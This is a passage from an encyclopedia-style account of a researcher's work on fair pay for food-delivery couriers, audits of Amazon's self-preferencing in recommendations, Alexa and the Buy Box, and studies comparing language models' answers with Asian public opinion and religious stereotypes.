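Nair and colleagues proved, under idealised assumptions, that the best promise is the actual ratio of total work to total logged-in time. If the platform promises less, it has to pay a higher rate for all the work. If it promises more, there is too little work to keep the promise, and costs fall no further. Work4Food favours couriers who are still below their guarantee when assigning orders, since the platform would have to pay them anyway. It also considers delivery times.

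Work4Food can also limit the number of couriers. A statistical model uses the time, the place and the numbers of orders and couriers to predict how much work a new courier would get. The platform admits more couriers only while their expected pay is above the minimum. The table gives results for the smallest city, with a fixed guarantee for Work4Food.

| Measure | FoodMatch | FairFoody | Work4Food | Work4Food with limited numbers |
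|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average delivery time (minutes) | 15.7 | 16.0 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| Gini coefficient of hourly income | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Average work per courier (hours) | 1.83 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| Carbon dioxide (tonnes) | 46 | 68 | 46 | 41 |

Work4Food without the limit comes close to FairFoody on equality and avoids the extra travel. It cost platforms up to 25% less than the other two algorithms would with the same guarantee.

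One objection to the limit is that it protects some workers by shutting out others. Nair and colleagues note that most couriers in developing countries with high unemployment have no other source of income, but they do not report how many couriers were turned away or estimate what those couriers would lose. The limit also raised the Gini coefficient of hourly income in all three cities, more than doubling it in the smallest. However, it made the amount of work couriers had to do to earn the minimum more equal.

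If a platform admits everyone, couriers can spend hours logged in with little to do. But Work4Food's top-ups already guarantee the minimum without a limit on admissions. The limit mainly saves the platform money, reducing top-ups by up to 70%. A platform that uses it shifts some of the cost of the guarantee onto the people it turns away.

Chakraborty argued for limiting the number of couriers when IIT Delhi publicised Work4Food in January 2024. He said in a news-agency report carried by The Week, *IIT-Delhi researchers propose solution for fair compensation to food-delivery agents in India*, that the algorithm would ensure that every delivery worker earned more than the minimum wage. To avoid raising costs for platforms or consumers, he recommended using workers more efficiently and "reducing the habit of over-provisioning", which is taking on more couriers than the orders require. Platforms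 could predict demand from past data and bring in workers when needed. He added that less unnecessary travel would reduce air pollution.

The claim about costs probably depends on the limit. In one of the larger cities, at the same hourly rate, Work4Food without the limit cost about 6% more than FoodMatch with no guarantee. Work4Food's formula also does not deduct fuel or other expenses. IANS's *IIT Delhi develops 'Work4Food' for food delivery agents* cited a 2023 finding by Fairwork, a project that rates platforms' labour standards, that no major Indian food-delivery platform ensured the local minimum wage after such expenses. To meet Fairwork's standard, a platform using Work4Food would have to set its minimum above the legal wage.

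Chakraborty continued this work with Daman Deep Singh and Syamantak Das in *FairAssign* (2023), which uses randomness to assign drivers more fairly. In a 2024 paper, Singh, Amit Kumar and Chakraborty extended the k-server problem, a classic puzzle about sending a few servers to requests as they arrive, to food delivery. They aimed to make the worst-off courier as well off as possible.

No platform is known to have adopted FairFoody or Work4Food, and Indian law does not require a guarantee like Work4Food's. The Code on Social Security, 2020, which took effect in November 2025, recognises gig and platform workers and provides for benefits such as accident insurance and health cover. Platforms must contribute 1–2% of their annual turnover to a fund for these workers, capped at 5% of what they pay the workers. The code does not entitle gig and platform workers to a minimum wage, which national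 law reserves for employees.

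## Audits of Amazon and tests of language models

Amazon sells its own brands, known as *private labels*, in competition with producers who depend on its marketplace. Examples include AmazonBasics and Solimo. In *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021), Dash, Chakraborty, Ghosh, Mukherjee and Gummadi tested whether Amazon's recommendations favour these products. The title echoes a US senator's remark that a platform can be an umpire or a player, but not both. Chakraborty did the work at MPI-SWS.

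### Recommendations as a network

Amazon's product pages show two kinds of related items. Items under "Customers who viewed this item also viewed" are *organic*, meaning Amazon derives the list from customers' browsing. Items under "Sponsored products related to this item" are advertisements. Sellers bid for these places, but Amazon can also use them for its own products.

The team studied backpacks and batteries on Amazon's Indian site. Their program opened a product page, recorded both lists, added any new products to a queue and repeated this until the queue was empty. It used one account and one internet address, because Amazon adapts its recommendations to the customer. The program found 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries. Amazon's own products made up only about 1.5% of the backpacks and 0.3% of the batteries (17 products).

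The team then turned each kind of list into a network. Every product is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if A's page recommends B. The number of arrows pointing to a product is the number of pages that recommend it. The team used the organic network as the baseline, assuming that it reflects customers' interests.

| Average number of pages recommending a product | Organic | Sponsored |
|---|---|---|
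| Amazon backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Other backpacks | 34 | 52 |
| Amazon batteries | 46 | 520 |
| Other batteries | 11 | 9 |

Part of the gap for batteries exists because 4,357 of the 5,335 batteries from other brands had no sponsored recommendations, compared with only one of Amazon's. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same five researchers and the legal scholars Jens Frankenreiter and Stefan Bechtold, gives figures without these products. Among the remaining batteries, Amazon's averaged 553 sponsored recommendations and 46 organic ones, about twelve times as many sponsored as organic. Other brands' batteries averaged 46 and 13, about three and a half times as many.

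Counting pages treats a popular page and an obscure one alike. To estimate exposure more realistically, the team simulated a shopper who wanders through the network. At each step the shopper follows a recommendation with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to another product, more often a popular one. Pages show recommendations in panels of seven, and the model gives each panel half the weight of the one before. A product's exposure is its share of the shopper's visits. The team measured the overall difference between the two networks as:

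exposure bias = Σᵢ Eₛ(i) × log(Eₛ(i) / Eₒ(i))

Here Eₛ(i) and Eₒ(i) are product i's exposure in the sponsored and organic networks. The result is zero if the two are the same for every product. It was 2.19 for batteries and 1.27 for backpacks. Amazon had nearly a quarter of all battery exposure in the sponsored network, the most of any brand and 160% more than its share in the organic network. Duracell gained 43%, while Panasonic lost nearly 35%. About 76% of batteries and 68% of backpacks had at least a fifth less exposure in the sponsored network than in the organic one.

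To check whether Amazon's products gained because they were better, the team ran a regression that accounted for customer ratings, the number of ratings, the seller's rating and whether Amazon handled delivery. With these held equal, the results imply that a private-label battery had about 15 times as many sponsored recommendations as another battery, but only 2.6 times as many organic ones. A private-label backpack had about twice as many sponsored recommendations but 17% fewer organic ones. The regression did not include advertising budgets, which outsiders cannot see, so it cannot show whether Amazon outbid its rivals or gave itself the advertising space.

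When a US House antitrust subcommittee asked Amazon about this in 2019, before the audit, the company replied that, like all retailers, it decides how to use the space in its stores according to what customers will find most helpful. It added that it gives up advertising fees whenever it keeps a space for itself. Dash and colleagues objected that Amazon may know what its rivals are bidding, and that reserving some places can raise the price of the rest. Their backpack results also make Amazon's claim about helpfulness less convincing, since customers' own browsing gave Amazon's backpacks no advantage over similar products. The team asked for more transparency about how Amazon places these advertisements and suggested limiting how far sponsored exposure may differ from organic exposure.

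### Voice shopping, search advertisements and sellers

Shoppers using Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, have far less choice than those using its website. Alexa describes a single product, often with a short reason for choosing it, and puts it in the customer's cart. For *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (2022), Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues made 1,000 shopping requests through an Echo speaker in India and ran the same searches on Amazon's website at the same time. Alexa picked the top organic search result only 32% of the time.

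Alexa's reasons for its choices were often misleading. It described the product as "a top result" for 251 requests, and most of the 100 people the team surveyed took this to mean the first result. Only 19% of these products were first, and 66 were not on the first page. For another 662 requests, the reason was "Amazon's Choice", a label that Amazon says it gives to highly rated, well-priced products. All 662 had at least four stars out of five, but only 23% were among the five cheapest on the page.

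The team also asked the 100 participants to choose between Alexa's product and the top search result for 30 requests where the two differed. Participants preferred the search result 73% of the time. Most were men and most were in their twenties, so other customers might choose differently. The study shows that Alexa's choices poorly match what customers want, but it does not show that Alexa favoured Amazon's own products.

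Advertisements also affect ordinary searches. In *Sponsored is the New Organic*, Dash, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) simulated 4,800 searches on Amazon's sites in India, the United States, Germany and France. In 85% of cases, at least one advertisement came before the first organic result. Almost half of the sponsored products did not appear in the first three pages of organic results. In more than half of the cases, the top sponsored products cost 50% more than the corresponding organic ones.

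Amazon presents sponsored results as a way for new sellers to be seen, and says that it shows only offers good enough to compete for its main purchase button. This is a reasonable defence against part of the criticism. Organic rank depends on past clicks and purchases, so a good new product may rank low because few people have found it. The higher prices are harder to defend, and the US Federal Trade Commission raised similar concerns when it sued Amazon in 2023. Amazon labels its advertisements, but in small grey type, and in an earlier survey about half of its customers could not tell them from organic results.

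*Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (2024), by the same five researchers, examines sellers rather than products. When several sellers offer the same item, Amazon puts one of them in the "Buy Box", the panel with the purchase button, which accounts for more than 80% of sales. The antitrust paper summarises data on over 70,000 contests for the Buy Box in the same four countries. Amazon won more than 80% of those it entered. In India, where it may not sell directly, the figure is for joint ventures such as Cloudtail and Appario. In the United States and India, a rival had a lower price in a quarter of Amazon's wins.

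Customers might still prefer Amazon for its reliability, so the team showed 200 people the four cheapest offers for products of this kind. They chose Amazon 31% of the time, while Amazon had held the Buy Box for the same products more than 80% of the time. The gap was much smaller in India, where 54% chose Amazon's affiliates. The survey used only products for which Amazon had won the Buy Box without the lowest price, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the marketplace.

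Sellers who pay Amazon to store and ship their goods have another advantage. If a customer complains only about delivery, Amazon accepts responsibility, crosses out the review and leaves it out of the seller's rating. Sellers who ship their own goods get no such help. In all four countries, Amazon had crossed out more than half of the reviews with three stars or fewer for the sellers it ships for. With those reviews counted, these sellers had lower ratings than those who ship their own goods in India, the United States and Germany. Leaving the reviews out is fair to sellers who aren't to blame for Amazon's late deliveries, but it makes the ratings less useful to customers who want to know which order is likely to arrive on time.

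### What an audit can prove in law

A pattern that favours Amazon does not prove that Amazon broke the law. Dash and colleagues explain in the antitrust paper that neither American nor European competition law automatically forbids *self-preferencing*, in which a platform favours its own products. Authorities usually weigh the harm to competition against benefits such as lower prices or more investment in quality. In its 2021 judgment on Google Shopping, the European Union's General Court upheld a decision against Google for promoting its own price-comparison service, but noted that shutting out a competitor does not always harm competition.

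An audit can measure how often a platform favours itself, and a survey can show whether customers would have made the same choice. Neither can establish the company's intent or the overall effect on competition. A neutral marketplace is also hard to define, because customers form their preferences partly by using Amazon. Someone who has bought from its Buy Box for years may trust Amazon as a result.

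Audits may matter more under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which came fully into force in 2024. Article 6(5) bars the largest platforms, including Amazon, from ranking their own products more favourably than similar products from others. A platform cannot justify the practice by showing that it has benefits, and fines can reach 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Regulators would still have to show that the products were similar and that the ranking was unequal, and an audit can help measure both. The existing studies don't establish a breach. The private-label and Alexa data came from India, and the team collected the seller data before Cloudtail stopped trading in 2022.

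The seven authors warn that the burden of regulating page design in detail could outweigh the benefits, and that some interventions may be best avoided. They would prefer obligations that software can check at scale, along with clearer legal permission for researchers to collect data from platforms. In the United States, the House subcommittee's report went further and recommended possibly separating Amazon's marketplace from its private-label business.

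### Comparing language models with public opinion

Chakraborty has since applied a similar approach to language models, using opinion surveys as the standard of comparison. In these papers, "alignment" means *opinion alignment*, or how closely a model's answers to survey questions match those of a given population. In AI safety, the word usually means making a system pursue the goals its designers intend, so a model could match Indian public opinion perfectly and still be unsafe.

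In *Sometimes the Model doth preach*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2025) asked which people in Asia ten open language models most resembled. Anyone can download the models, which were versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with between three and nine billion parameters. The questions came from Pew Research Center surveys on religion and society. The surveys covered 29,999 people in India, 10,390 in five East Asian countries and territories (including Vietnam), and 13,122 in six countries of South and Southeast Asia.

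The team asked the models the questions in English and took the answer to which each model gave the highest probability. They then calculated the *Hamming distance* between each model and every respondent, which is the share of questions the two answered differently. Among the respondents closest to each model, they recorded the most common age group, religion, sex and other characteristics, using the closest 1,000 respondents for India and the closest 100 for the other places.

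Most models had nearly the same profile in India: a married Hindu man aged 35 to 44 from the general castes, living in the rural north. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because about four in five Indians are Hindu. The 1,000 respondents closest to a model would probably be mostly Hindu even if its answers had nothing to do with religion. The paper acknowledges that the profiles reflect who took part in the surveys. The South Korean result is more interesting because the models were closest to Buddhists over 60, although most respondents had no religion.

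The team also tried to make two small Llama models answer like members of particular Indian religions. They assigned a religion through a multiple-choice question, a description or a direct instruction. When asked to explain its answers as a Muslim, a model used Arabic greetings, but the opinions in its answers hardly changed.

In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) used the same surveys again with a better measure, comparing the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it. They tested GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Human translators put the questions into local languages, including Hindi, Sinhala, Thai and Korean.

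For answers that form a scale, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the team calculated a representativeness score:

representativeness = 1 − W / (N − 1), averaged over all questions

N is the number of possible answers. W, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability must move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn the model's answers into the public's. If the public splits 50%, 30% and 20% over three answers and the model splits 70%, 20% and 10%, W is 0.3 and the score is 0.85. The team's two main measures, Jensen–Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance, ignore the order of the answers. Both run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones.

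The paper concludes that models represent opinion well on most social questions but consistently fail on religion. Its own figures for the two commercial models support this only weakly. GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2% for representativeness on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, and Gemini scored 94.6% and 89.9%. But the non-religious figures are identical to those for questions about politics and government alone, and other non-religious questions scored lower. GPT-4o-Mini did worse on demographic questions, at 88.8%, than on religion. On the two main measures, GPT-4o-Mini's results barely changed for religion and Gemini's improved slightly. The sorting was also crude. A question counted as religious only if it contained the word "religion" or "religious", so one about prayer might have been left out.

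Asking in the local language helped on one measure but hardly at all on the other:

| Model and place | Jensen–Shannon, English | Jensen–Shannon, local | Hellinger, English | Hellinger, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Sri Lanka (Sinhala) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2, Taiwan (Chinese) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B, South Korea (Korean) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

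In both languages, Llama's answers for Taiwan remained very far from public opinion. Telling a commercial model that it was a citizen of the country also brought its answers on religion closer to the survey. This may not make the model a good stand-in for real people, because its answers can move closer to the average while still making citizens seem too predictable. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, gave 28 models the demographic traits of Americans and found that the models' answers on different questions were much more tightly linked than real people's are.

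The clearest evidence of harm came from a separate test, IndiBias, which asks a model whether positive or negative descriptions of a group are more plausible. The team scored the descriptions with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and subtracted the positive rating from the negative one. GPT-4o-Mini rated negative descriptions as more plausible for Shia Muslims (+28.9), Sunni Muslims (+23.3), Jains (+16.8) and Parsis (+16.5), and positive descriptions as more plausible for Hindus (−13.0), Sikhs (−9.3) and Christians (−5.0).

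In a Korean test, GPT-4o-Mini's accuracy on questions about religion rose from 62.5% to 95% when the question contained enough information to determine the answer. The model seems to rely on stereotypes mostly when that information is missing.

### Wording and minorities

A model's answers can depend on how someone asks the question, so a single score may reflect the prompt more than the model. *Mind the Gap* cites work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who found in 2025 that changes in prompt format and choice of questions can reverse alignment scores. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem when models assigned religions to imaginary people. Most of the results differed significantly depending on whether the prompt asked for the religion directly.

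In *Sometimes the Model doth preach*, Shankar and colleagues used software to paraphrase each question, ran each prompt with five random seeds and kept the most common answer. This makes the result steadier but hides how much the answers varied. In *Mind the Gap*, they read the probabilities directly, which removes the randomness of generating text but not the effect of wording. The small differences between religious and other questions are therefore hard to trust. The larger ones, such as Llama's poor match with Taiwan, are less likely to come from wording alone.

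It is also debatable whether a model should match public opinion at all. If 70% of a country distrusts a minority, a perfectly aligned model gives the distrustful answer a probability of 70%. If it always picks its most likely answer, users will see that view every time. Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, found this winner-takes-all tendency in GPT-4, which represented dominant religious and caste groups far beyond their share of the population. Prompts that encouraged diversity had only limited and inconsistent effects. The problem also appears outside India and in newer models. The Catholic Times reported a study of 20 models, including Grok 4.20, in which every model favoured Catholics over Jehovah's Witnesses.

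Chakraborty and his co-authors warn in the 2025 paper that models with a single profile could spread a dominant worldview and undermine minority perspectives, and *Mind the Gap* tests for stereotypes as well as agreement with surveys. These two standards can conflict where a prejudice is common, because a model that reproduces public opinion will do badly on a test that penalises stereotypes. The papers measure both but do not settle which should take priority. Avoiding the stereotype seems better for a chatbot that gives advice, but a model that stands in for survey respondents has to reproduce the prejudice to be accurate.
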